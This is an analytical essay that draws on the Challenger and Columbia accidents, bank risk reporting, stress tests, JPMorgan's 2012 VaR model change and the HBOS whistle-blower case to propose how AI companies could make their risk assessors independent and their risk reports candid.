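Feynman had described much the same drift. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the boosters were not designed for rings to erode. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack running a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, because its design called for no cracks.

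The testimony partly supports Vaughan. Boisjoly himself said he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal temperatures, and Mulloy was still defending his reasoning to the commission after the accident. The Rogers Commission was harsher. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, it found that the joints were hazardous and that both Thiokol's and Marshall's managers "had known (or should have known)" this. In *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of its own report, the commission added that NASA had played down the joint problems in briefings as the problems grew worse.

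The commission's wording leaves open whether the failure was shading ("had known") or an honest mistake ("should have known"). It was probably both. Gradual drift explains well why NASA was still flying with those joints in 1986, but it explains much less well why Lund changed his recommendation within half an hour, on little new evidence, after his superior told him to think like a manager.

Better incentives can make people report what they believe about a risk, but correcting a mistaken belief takes other measures. A manager who sincerely puts the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 will report that figure whether or not a bonus depends on the launch. A proper scoring rule would also reward the manager for reporting it, and would expose the error only after a shuttle had been lost. To check the estimate, someone who had no part in the earlier decisions can repeat the analysis and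 compare the results with the original design.

Asking people at several levels for separate estimates also helps, and a company can do this before any accident. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman described having engineers and their manager at Marshall each write an estimate for the engines on a piece of paper. If estimates inside one organisation differ by a factor of a thousand, something is wrong, whether through dishonesty or poor communication.

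One part of the shuttle programme already used adversarial testing. After the programmers finished testing the flight software, an independent group tested it again, acting as a sceptical customer would. The group had found errors only about six times, and the programme investigated the origin of each one. Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards there. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they considered them unnecessary so late in the programme, and Feynman thought this was a mistake.

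### Columbia: three requests for a picture

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle burned up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. *Decision-making during the flight*, part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, lists three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The head of the group reviewing the film made the first, to shuttle manager Wayne Hale, the day after the launch. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager called Lambert Austin, another NASA manager, on behalf of worried staff. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, emailed his superiors to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)"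 for outside help.

Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, which began preparing to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, then called around to ask who had a "requirement" for them. The people she asked said they had none, but she never asked the engineers studying the damage. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

Those engineers heard that they could have pictures only if they showed a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that managers were again making engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it was safe. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other engineers said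 they had expected ridicule if they pressed the point.

Ham had reasons to want the foam to be harmless. She was due to help manage the next launch, and under its rules NASA had to resolve serious problems before flying again. A delay would have threatened the 19 February 2004 space station deadline, which headquarters was determined to meet. But she may well have believed what she said. A trusted expert on the heat-resistant tiles kept telling managers that any damage would need only routine maintenance, and she thought nothing could be done for the crew anyway. The board later concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached them in time if managers had confirmed the damage within the first week.

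The engineers made a sincere error too. They applied a computer model to a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the pieces used to test the model. It predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but it usually overstated damage, so they discounted the result. They reported that their analysis had large uncertainties but showed no threat to the flight. The manager who summarised this for Ham's team mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question. Even an assessor who feared no one might have signed that report, which is why the pictures mattered so much.

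Safety staff attended the meetings but challenged nothing, and NASA's most senior safety official left the decision about the pictures to the shuttle's managers. To prevent this, the Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the board found that NASA had created the office without giving it that authority, and that each space center had kept its own safety staff under its own director. After 87 safe flights, NASA was again under schedule pressure and its safety staff were again silent.

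### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take certain decisions away from the shuttle programme. Warwick, in Flight International, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board proposed an independent technical authority, which NASA headquarters would fund directly. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost". A separate safety organisation would have its own budget and direct authority over safety staff.

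The authority's proposed powers addressed what had gone wrong. It would control technical requirements and every waiver, so a project manager could no longer waive a launch restriction six times without his superiors knowing. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Marshall had not classified damaged O-rings as one, and after foam came off the tank in October 2002, managers also classified that loss as something less serious and kept flying. Finally, the authority would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

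NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated it to selected engineers outside the programmes. About a year later, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA spread the authority through the space centers. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. Their holders provide independent oversight and can take a disagreement up their own reporting line. But according to NASA's *General FAQs*, the programme manager is "still ultimately responsible" for both safety and success.

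This retreats from the board's idea, since the person who answers for the schedule again has the main responsibility for safety. The arrangement is defensible, because engineers who work apart from a project can lose touch with its details, and a manager who can leave safety to another office may stop thinking about it. But NASA's version depends on the technical authorities being willing to object, which the safety staff failed to do in 2003.

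Members of an outside task group that oversaw the shuttle's return to flight in 2005 wrote, in observations published by SpaceRef, that NASA had concentrated on the 15 recommendations it had to meet before flying again. They thought it had missed the chance to deal with the dysfunctional behaviour behind both accidents. They wrote this before Griffin's changes had taken effect.

In 2017 NASA began its own review of whether technical authority met the board's intent. The council in charge approved a plan for smaller recommendations but ordered no change to the structure, according to NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018). NASA was judging its own reform, so the decision to keep the structure is weak evidence that it works. In December 2023 NASA revised its governance policy to clarify aspects of technical authority. An earlier revision had updated the procedure for dissenting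 opinions and renamed it "formal dissent".

The flight record is weak evidence that the reforms after Columbia worked. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without a loss, but at the programme's average risk it had about a 72% chance of doing so without any reform. NASA also completed 87 safe flights between the two accidents, even as its old habits were returning.

The evidence also lacks a comparison group. Investigators studied two flights that ended in disaster, but nobody has counted the flights on which engineers objected, managers went ahead and nothing happened. Without that count, nobody can say how many safe launches an independent authority would have delayed for each dangerous one it stopped. The evidence on how warnings get lost is much better, because testimony and e-mails from two accidents 17 years apart show managers demanding proof of danger and objections failing to reach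 the people in charge. Statistical evidence on whether independence helps comes from banks, where researchers could compare many firms.

An AI company could copy the board's design fairly directly. A unit with its own budget and no launch targets would decide whether to waive a required test and whether a surprising result counts as a warning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have that power, because the company's leaders can decide without it. Gradual loosening of standards would be harder to spot than at NASA. The shuttle's design specified that the rings should not erode, so anyone who looked it up could see how far standards had moved. Much of what an AI model does has no such specification. Before testing, the unit would have to list the results that would count as anomalies, and it would have to keep the old versions when it changed the list.

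## Bank risk figures and stress tests: requiring a bad scenario

NASA's managers could believe for years in an estimate of the shuttle's risk that was far too low, because the only real test was losing a shuttle. Large banks estimate their trading risk every day, and their losses show within months whether the estimates were too low. Researchers using these records found that banks understated their risk most when an honest figure would have cost them most. Since the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors have also stopped letting each bank choose which disasters to consider. They now write a severe scenario themselves and estimate what the bank would lose in it.

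### Value at risk

Banks usually measure trading risk by value at risk, or VaR, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so a bank that loses $11 million on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that would be ruined on its worst day.

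The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, let banks calculate VaR with their own models and tied their capital requirements to the result. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and raising more of it is expensive. Under the Committee's original formula, a bank scaled its one-day VaR up to ten days and multiplied that figure by three. A bank that reported a VaR of $10 million therefore needed roughly $95 million of capital, while one that reported $8 million needed only $76 million.

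Supervisors check the figures by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank loses more than its reported VaR. If there are more than four exceptions in a year, the multiplier rises, up to a maximum of 4. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its VaR by a fifth can expect about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three. At eight exceptions, the multiplier is 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $95 million. Apart from closer scrutiny, the penalty only cancels the saving from understating VaR, and it comes late. By then the bank may find capital easier to raise, or calm markets may have kept losses too small to reveal the understatement.

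### When banks under-reported

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested whether banks took advantage of this. They collected 497 quarterly observations from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank with an accurate 99% VaR should have about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, however risky its trading, because a riskier bank should report a higher VaR. Exceptions are therefore a much better sign of under-reporting than losses.

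The banks' average of 0.54 exceptions per quarter over the whole period looked accurate, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 after that. The crisis surprised honest banks too, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. Banks short of equity, the shareholders' stake, had the most to gain from a low risk figure. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions over the next three months.

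The link was stronger in banks with relatively large trading businesses, after a bank's share price fell, and when the whole financial system was under stress, so the figures were least reliable when supervisors most needed them.

The weaker banks may have had worse models that failed in the crisis, so the researchers used the penalty rule to separate bad models from bad incentives. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, whereas a bank with five already faces many of the consequences. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it, and there is no obvious reason for a model to get much worse between the fourth exception and the fifth. This isn't conclusive, because there were only 16 banks, and a bank with five exceptions may be going through a rougher period than a bank with four.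 But when banks were short of equity, their reported VaR also responded less to recent market swings, as it would if staff were choosing calmer assumptions.

Studies of other bank data found similar results. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks that lent to the same borrower through a syndicate and found that those with less capital reported lower risk than the other lenders. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods of calculating VaR, much as an AI company might choose a weak test.

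These banks' average over twelve years would have passed almost any audit, so an AI company that checks its assessors' calibration should look separately at the forecasts they made when a launch was at stake.

### JPMorgan's new model

E-mails and recorded calls from one case in 2012 come close to showing who shaded a figure and what they were thinking, which quarterly data can't show. JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. In mid-January the office's trades broke both its own VaR limit of $95 million and the bank-wide limit of $125 million.

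According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank temporarily raised its overall limit to $140 million instead of taking the obvious step of selling some of the position. Meanwhile, the office hurried a new VaR model through approval. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer each replied "I approve" to the request for a higher limit. When the new model took effect at the end of January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million on the same positions.

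Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, had designed the model at their manager's request. He had never designed a VaR model before. The bank's reviewers found problems with it but approved it before anyone had fixed them. Hagan then ran it himself, typing data into spreadsheets for hours each day. The bank later found an error that had probably halved the model's estimate of market volatility.

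Someone recommended cutting the office's VaR limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. By the end of March the traders had increased the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. On 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one, about twice the limit.

The people involved had some reason to think the old model was too strict. Hagan told the subcommittee that losses had not exceeded the old model's VaR on any day in the previous year, though a 95% VaR should be exceeded about 12 times a year. But they also wanted a lower risk figure. In December the traders' manager had estimated that new models could provide more than half of a $13 billion cut in risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank needs. The subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers questioned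 why the risk figure had fallen so far.

Another measure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in severely stressed markets. In early March, the bank's analysts put that loss at $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told the traders' manager that the numbers looked like "garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The close match is partly luck, since the estimate was for an extreme year and credit markets were fairly calm. Still, the traders made some of their most damaging purchases in the second half of March, so the bank had time to act on the warning.

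An AI company could halve a reported danger in the same way, by replacing a test its model fails with one its developers consider more realistic. Banks guard against this by running the old and new risk models side by side for several months, a sensible precaution that JPMorgan skipped. A company that changes a test should also reset the warning line, and someone other than the model's developers should explain any large drop.

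### A scenario someone else writes

In a supervisory stress test, the regulator, not the bank, chooses the bad scenario. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a hypothetical recession for the largest banks. In 2026 it tested 32 of them. In that year's scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed calculates their losses with its own models. Large banks must also run their own tests and report their projected losses. The Fed uses the results of its own test to help set each bank's capital requirement.

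In an ordinary risk report, the analyst decides whether a housing crash is worth mentioning, and colleagues may take the mention as a sign of pessimism or disloyalty. In a stress test, the regulator tells every bank to assume a crash, so an analyst who writes that the bank would lose $8 billion isn't predicting one. The analyst also can't leave the crash out, because the regulator would notice immediately.

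In the earlier payoff example, an assessor lost 20 units by reporting a 10% danger honestly and faced an expected penalty of 6 for understating it. Suppose 15 of those 20 units came from raising the subject at all. If the scenario is required, the assessor loses only 5 by being honest, slightly less than the expected penalty for understating the danger. The assessor can still understate how much the bank would lose, so it matters that the Fed does its own calculation.

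There is some evidence that stress tests reveal things outsiders don't know. US supervisors ran the first one on the 19 largest banks in 2009. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had already largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but not how short they were. This finding concerns what supervisors disclosed and doesn't establish that banks' own staff became more candid.

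### What can go wrong with a known scenario

A prescribed scenario is only useful if it is severe enough and stays up to date. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, had a stress test set by law. Both were still passing it in 2008, the year the government had to take them over. W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), blamed a house-price scenario that was too mild and a model that the regulator had left unchanged while the mortgage market changed. The regulator had written the model into a public rule, which made it slow to revise.

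Publishing the model also helps banks find and buy assets whose risks it understates, which improves their test results without making them safer. For years the Fed kept the details of its models secret, partly for this reason. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, gave another reason in 2013: banks might copy the Fed's models, and in the resulting "model monoculture" they would all miss the same risks.

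The Fed has since changed course. Banking groups sued it in December 2024, demanding more openness and a say in the tests. The following October, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its models and to take public comment on its scenarios every year. After the first round of comments, the Fed made the assumed shocks to some securities and commodities in the 2026 test milder, although it described the final scenarios as substantially similar to those it had proposed. The Federal Reserve (2026) also kept banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first revise its models in response to comments.

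Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the largest banks' total capital fell less in the June 2026 stress test than in any other since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. Either stronger banks or an easier test would produce that result.

The Fed's board finalised the changes on 30 September by six votes to one. From 2028, it will also average each bank's results over two years when setting capital requirements. The board expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially altering their overall level, according to 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that he had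 earlier favoured making the tests non-binding and raising minimum capital instead.

There is a good case for openness, since outsiders can find mistakes in a published model, and JPMorgan's error survived for months because few people looked. One of the new rules also makes tuning harder, because banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss. The averaging seems harder to defend, because it delays bad news. If a bank's stressed loss rises from 3% to 5% of its assets, the first requirement after the rise will reflect a loss of only 4%. Averaging delays improvements equally, so it doesn't favour banks in the long run, but a supervisor usually has more reason to act quickly on a deterioration.

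Stress tests also leave out probability. The Fed emphasised that its scenarios are not "forecasts", as FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes. This makes them easier to discuss, because nobody has to defend a prediction. But whoever decides whether to release an AI model needs to know whether the chance of a terrible outcome is 10% or 0.001%, so a company would have to ask its risk assessors for probabilities separately.

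### Starting from the failure

Whoever writes a scenario can also fail to think of the right one. In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes that it has failed and works backwards to what could have caused it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring these tests after the financial crisis. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had collapsed in 2007 because other institutions stopped lending to it, even though most of its borrowers were still repaying their loans. Someone who started by assuming that the bank had run out of cash in a week would have quickly found this cause, which a test built around a recession could easily have missed.

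The method would also have suited JPMorgan's portfolio, because anyone asked to explain an imaginary $6 billion loss would probably have started with the difficulty of reducing its positions. On 1 March 2012 the head of the Chief Investment Office's London operation wrote that if the office had to reduce its position, "we will not be able to defend our positions." The office had grown so large in its market that selling would push prices against it.

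Reverse tests allow analysts some of the choice they lose under a prescribed scenario. An analyst can attribute the hypothetical failure to a very unlikely event to avoid embarrassing anyone, so the supervisor has to be willing to reject such answers. Banks rarely publish their reverse tests, so it is hard to know how often analysts give answers like this.

A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, applies the same idea to a project. Before the work starts, the leader tells the team that the project has failed badly, and each member writes down reasons why. This appeals to an assessor because finding fault becomes the task, and someone who lists no reasons looks unimaginative instead of loyal.

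Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, published as *Back to the Future*. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%, a claim many management guides repeat. The researchers asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or merely possible. They counted and classified the reasons people gave, but didn't measure whether those reasons were correct. People gave fuller explanations, with more concrete happenings, when they took the event as certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference by itself.

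The experiment therefore supports telling people "this has failed" instead of "this might fail" if the aim is a longer and more specific list. It provides no evidence that the list contains the true cause, or that people with careers at stake will write down what they privately fear. A later study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. That can help against overconfidence, but lower confidence isn't necessarily more accurate, which matters to a company worried about over-warning.

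### A downside case for an AI company

OpenAI's Safeguards Report already covers how a model could cause severe harm, but the staff who write it choose which scenarios to describe. A board could choose one scenario in advance, such as "Our tests missed that the model can guide an amateur through a hazardous laboratory procedure, and it has been on sale since Monday." The assessors would then have to state how the company would notice, how soon, and what harm would occur by then.

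Requiring a bad scenario might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. If the board had told assessors to assume that the company had underestimated its model, the assessors would have had to report that no monitoring was running on the model.

Suppose the assessors in the laboratory case expect three people a week to get help that works from the model. Their answers might look like this, with invented numbers.

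| The board's question | The assessors' answer |
|---|---|
| How would we notice? | Each week, staff who review suspicious conversations have a 4% chance of spotting the problem, and outside researchers have a 2% chance |
| How soon? | There is an even chance that we would know within about 11 weeks |
| With what harm by then? | About 34 people would have the instructions |
| What could we undo? | We could block further requests within a day, but could not take back what people had copied |

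The board can act on this without anyone claiming that the model is dangerous. If the company doubled the reviewers' chance to 8%, it would have a 50% chance of noticing within about 7 weeks, and by then about 20 people would have the instructions.

The board should also vary the scenario's details, because an assessor can make the answer look better by assuming a clumsy offender. If people split their requests across several accounts and the reviewers' weekly chance of noticing drops to 1%, the delay grows to about 23 weeks and the number of people to about 69. It is better to reveal the scenario only after testing and to use a new one for each model. Otherwise staff will prepare for the scenario they expect, as banks can. If the board is eager to launch, an external reviewer could choose the scenario.

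Before working on the scenario, each assessor should separately write down how likely it is that the tests missed such a danger. Psychologists have found that imagining an event in detail can make it seem more probable, so a vivid downside case could lead honest assessors to overestimate the risk.

Banks can use past recessions to estimate losses, whereas an AI company would have to guess many of these numbers. But it can check some of them without waiting for a disaster. With three offenders a week, a 4% weekly chance of catching one implies that reviewers catch about one offender in 75. The company could open 300 test accounts that make the same kind of requests and count how many the reviewers catch. If the assessors' figure is accurate, they should catch about four. If they catch none, the figure is probably too optimistic, since that would happen only about 2% of the time if it were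 accurate.

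## Bank risk officers before 2008: rank, reporting line and pay

A supervisor can prescribe a bad scenario once a year, but the rest of the time a bank relies on its own staff to say when a business is becoming dangerous. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) reports that in 1994 only 40% of large US banking groups had a chief risk officer or an equivalent official overseeing risk across the whole group. By 2008 all did, yet some lost far more than others in the financial crisis. Several researchers have tested whether the risk officer's rank, reporting line and pay help explain the difference.

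### An index of standing

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed groups that held 78% of US banking assets in 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six facts about each group:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
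- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They combined these into a single index, giving the most weight to features that tended to occur together. They measured exposure to large losses as the average fall in a group's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. This fall was typically 4.7%.

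Groups that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had worst-day falls about 11% smaller in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with worst-day falls 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method. This modest improvement would reduce a 4.7% fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%.

Strong risk officers may have changed nothing, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and choose strong risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banking groups that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and didn't strengthen it more than other groups did, so their attitude to risk seems to have been fairly fixed.

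But the 13% figure comes from comparing each group with itself, and a fixed attitude can't explain why a group had smaller falls after its own score rose. A group might still have turned cautious and promoted its risk officer at the same time. To address this, the researchers predicted each group's score from how much other groups of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, and the link with smaller falls remained. However, groups of similar size often share lines of business and face similar pressure from regulators, so this test doesn't fully answer the objection.

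It is also unclear which part of the index matters. In the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with a well-paid risk officer, and smaller falls and fewer bad loans mainly with an experienced, active board committee. When the researchers compared each banking group with itself over time, neither part alone was clearly linked to the size of its falls. On this evidence, a company that only gave its chief risk assessor a raise could expect little benefit.

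### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined the reporting line directly, using data on 85 US banks whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Compared with otherwise similar banks, returns were about 24 percentage points better where the risk officer reported to the board and about 28 points worse where the officer reported to the chief executive.

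These very large differences rest on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The researchers also adjusted for 14 other characteristics, which is a lot for 85 banks. They acknowledged that they had no valid way to rule out an unmeasured cause, such as a cautious board that wanted to hear from its risk officer. The direction of the result is believable, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

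Banks with a risk officer on the executive board did no better in the crisis than other banks. All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive sat on that board. By the study's estimates, banks with a risk committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met more than six times a year.

Both studies measured losses, not honesty. A powerful risk officer can reduce losses by blocking a trade, even if nobody's reports become more candid.

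### What pay does to judgement

*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) examined American subprime mortgages, many of which lenders sold to investors soon after making them. A lender that sells its loans has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay, but stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem. The researchers measured a risk manager's power by their share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Lenders with more powerful risk managers had lower default rates on their loans.

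Cautious lenders could again explain the result. A risk manager's share of pay also falls when the heads of sales get enormous bonuses, so a low share may reflect aggressive selling more than weak risk management.

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied an experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans. The officers made 31% more loans, the average loan grew by 15%, and the default rate rose by 28%. Because the change in pay happened within one lender, differences in caution between firms are unlikely to explain these results. Loan officers sell as well as judge, so the findings don't transfer directly to someone who only assesses risk. But a risk assessor with a launch bonus is in a similar position, because they get the bonus only if the launch is approved.

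### Paul Moore at HBOS

HBOS, a British bank formed from Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, nearly collapsed in 2008. Lloyds took it over, and The Independent reported that the combined group received £17 billion of public money. In February 2009 Paul Moore, HBOS's head of regulatory risk from 2002 to 2005, told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast, and that HBOS had dismissed him. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (Van Deventer, 2009) reproduces his memorandum.

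Moore reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis. By Moore's account, Ellis reprimanded him for suggesting to the audit committee that someone in his job needed a direct line to the non-executive directors, in case he had to criticise executives. Ellis reprimanded him again for circulating the full version of a report on Halifax's "over-eager" sales culture, which someone had left out of the committee's papers. The committee's chairman thanked Moore for circulating it. The company secretary left Moore's warning about sales growth out of the board minutes.

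James Crosby, the chief executive, then removed him, writing that the decision was "mine and mine alone". Moore managed whistle-blowing at HBOS, so he could hardly report his own case internally. He sued, and the bank paid him substantial damages in a settlement that included a promise of silence, which he later broke. His replacement came from sales and, according to Moore, had never worked in risk management.

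The bank had a stronger case than this account suggests. Ellis had replied at the time that minutes don't record every comment, and that directors had already seen the report. According to a statement by the Financial Services Authority (2009), then Britain's financial regulator, HBOS raised the status of risk management in a reorganisation by appointing a more senior group risk director. After consulting the regulator, and perhaps at its prompting, the audit committee had the accountants KPMG investigate Moore's complaints. KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. It found no evidence that HBOS had dismissed Moore for doing his job too robustly, and did not consider his replacement unfit for the post.

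But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, and Moore said it had failed to interview key witnesses. Its review did not cover his wider complaint about the bank's risk controls. The regulator was also in an awkward position because Crosby had become its deputy chairman. He resigned the day after the parliamentary hearing, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*. The regulator published its defence of the investigation a day later. Yet its assessment in December 2004 had found that HBOS's risk staff still needed more influence over the business.

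Later official inquiries supported Moore's claim that risk management at HBOS was weak. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the risk function had low status and that successive risk directors knew their prospects for promotion were in other parts of the bank. In 2015 the regulators' report criticised the board and the Financial Services Authority's supervision. Moore was right that HBOS was growing recklessly and responded poorly to criticism, but the warnings he described mostly concerned retail sales and did not identify the lending to companies that caused the bank's largest loan losses.

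Moore reached the audit committee, and its chairman listened, but he had no protection afterwards because the chief executive could still remove him. At an AI company, who can dismiss an assessor probably matters at least as much as whether the assessor has the right to attend a board meeting.

### The rule on paying control staff

In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities that became the Financial Stability Board that month, published its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. Under the third principle, a bank should pay its risk and finance control staff at a level that fits their importance and independently of the business they oversee. People in that business should have no influence over the control staff's pay.

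The two conditions address different failures. Staff whose pay depends on short-term results may distort the figures, while badly paid staff may lack the ability or authority to challenge anyone. The Forum cited surveys in which more than 80% of market participants blamed pay practices for some of the risk that led to the crisis. The surveys are evidence of wide agreement, but they don't show that this rule makes control staff more honest.

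### Why shares are a problem

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which can make up most of a family's wealth, as they did for Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. An assessor who owns company shares can't be paid independently of the business, since the value of the shares depends on how the business does.

Suppose an assessor holds shares worth $2 million, and an honest warning would delay a launch and reduce the shares' value by 3%, or $60,000. If the assessor stays silent and a disaster follows, the shares lose 80% of their value, or $1.6 million. An assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects to lose $16,000 by staying silent, which is $44,000 less than the warning would cost.

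With these invented figures, warning is better for the value of the assessor's shares only when the chance of disaster is above 3.75%. A smaller holding doesn't change that threshold, because it reduces both losses by the same proportion. But it does make silence less tempting, since an assessor with $200,000 in shares gains only $4,400 by staying silent, which conscience or professional pride could more easily outweigh.

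Aebi and colleagues found no significant link between the value of a chief executive's shareholding and the bank's performance in the crisis. This gives little support to the argument that shares encourage people to think about the company's long-term survival.

The simplest alternative is to pay assessors entirely in cash. The company would have to match what its researchers receive in shares, or its best assessors would leave to build models. Even then, if the share price triples, an assessor on a fair salary will watch colleagues become rich. The company can't compensate for this by raising the salary in line with the share price, because that would restore the link it was trying to remove.

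Paying assessors in cash also doesn't remove the financial stake they have through shares they already own. The company could require new assessors to exchange such shares for a diversified fund. If the shares don't trade publicly, the company or an investor would have to buy them at an agreed price. A fund of AI companies would be a poor substitute because rivals' shares might rise when an assessor's warning delays a launch, which could reward exaggerated warnings.

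Another option is to hold back part of the assessor's pay for several years. In September 2009 the Financial Stability Board issued standards for bank staff who take risks, under which a bank cancels unpaid bonuses if the firm or business line does badly. The same rule could penalize an assessor for a warning that cost the company money. It would be better to release the money once later checks confirm the assessor's reports, without waiting to see whether a disaster happens. Anyone who can cancel deferred pay can also use it to pressure the assessor, as OpenAI's former staff discovered. An outside trustee could hold the money to prevent this.

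Finally, the board could set assessors' pay, so that a manager could not cut an assessor's bonus for reporting bad news. This helps only if the directors who set the pay are fairly independent. They may own large stakes in the company, and they may ask the same manager how well the assessor is doing.

Paying assessors in cash and exchanging their existing shares looks like the best starting point, because it removes the conflict of interest before anyone has to write a report. The board should still set the salary. Deferred pay can wait until the company has back-checks that work. Other pressures would remain. If shares accounted for 8 of the 20 units the assessor lost by being honest in the earlier example, removing the shares would still leave a loss of 12, twice the expected penalty for shading. Much of that loss would come from harm to the assessor's promotion prospects and to the goodwill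 of colleagues who own shares.

### Internal audit at an AI company

Someone also has to check whether the company follows its own rules. At banks and listed companies, an internal audit unit does this. It examines whether management's controls work and reports directly to the board. Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that frontier AI developers need one too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how it might operate.

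A risk assessor judges how dangerous a model is, and an internal auditor checks whether the company made that judgement properly. An auditor who doesn't know how to make a biological weapon could still use the original test plan to discover that testers got two days instead of ten, or that someone raised a warning threshold after seeing the score.

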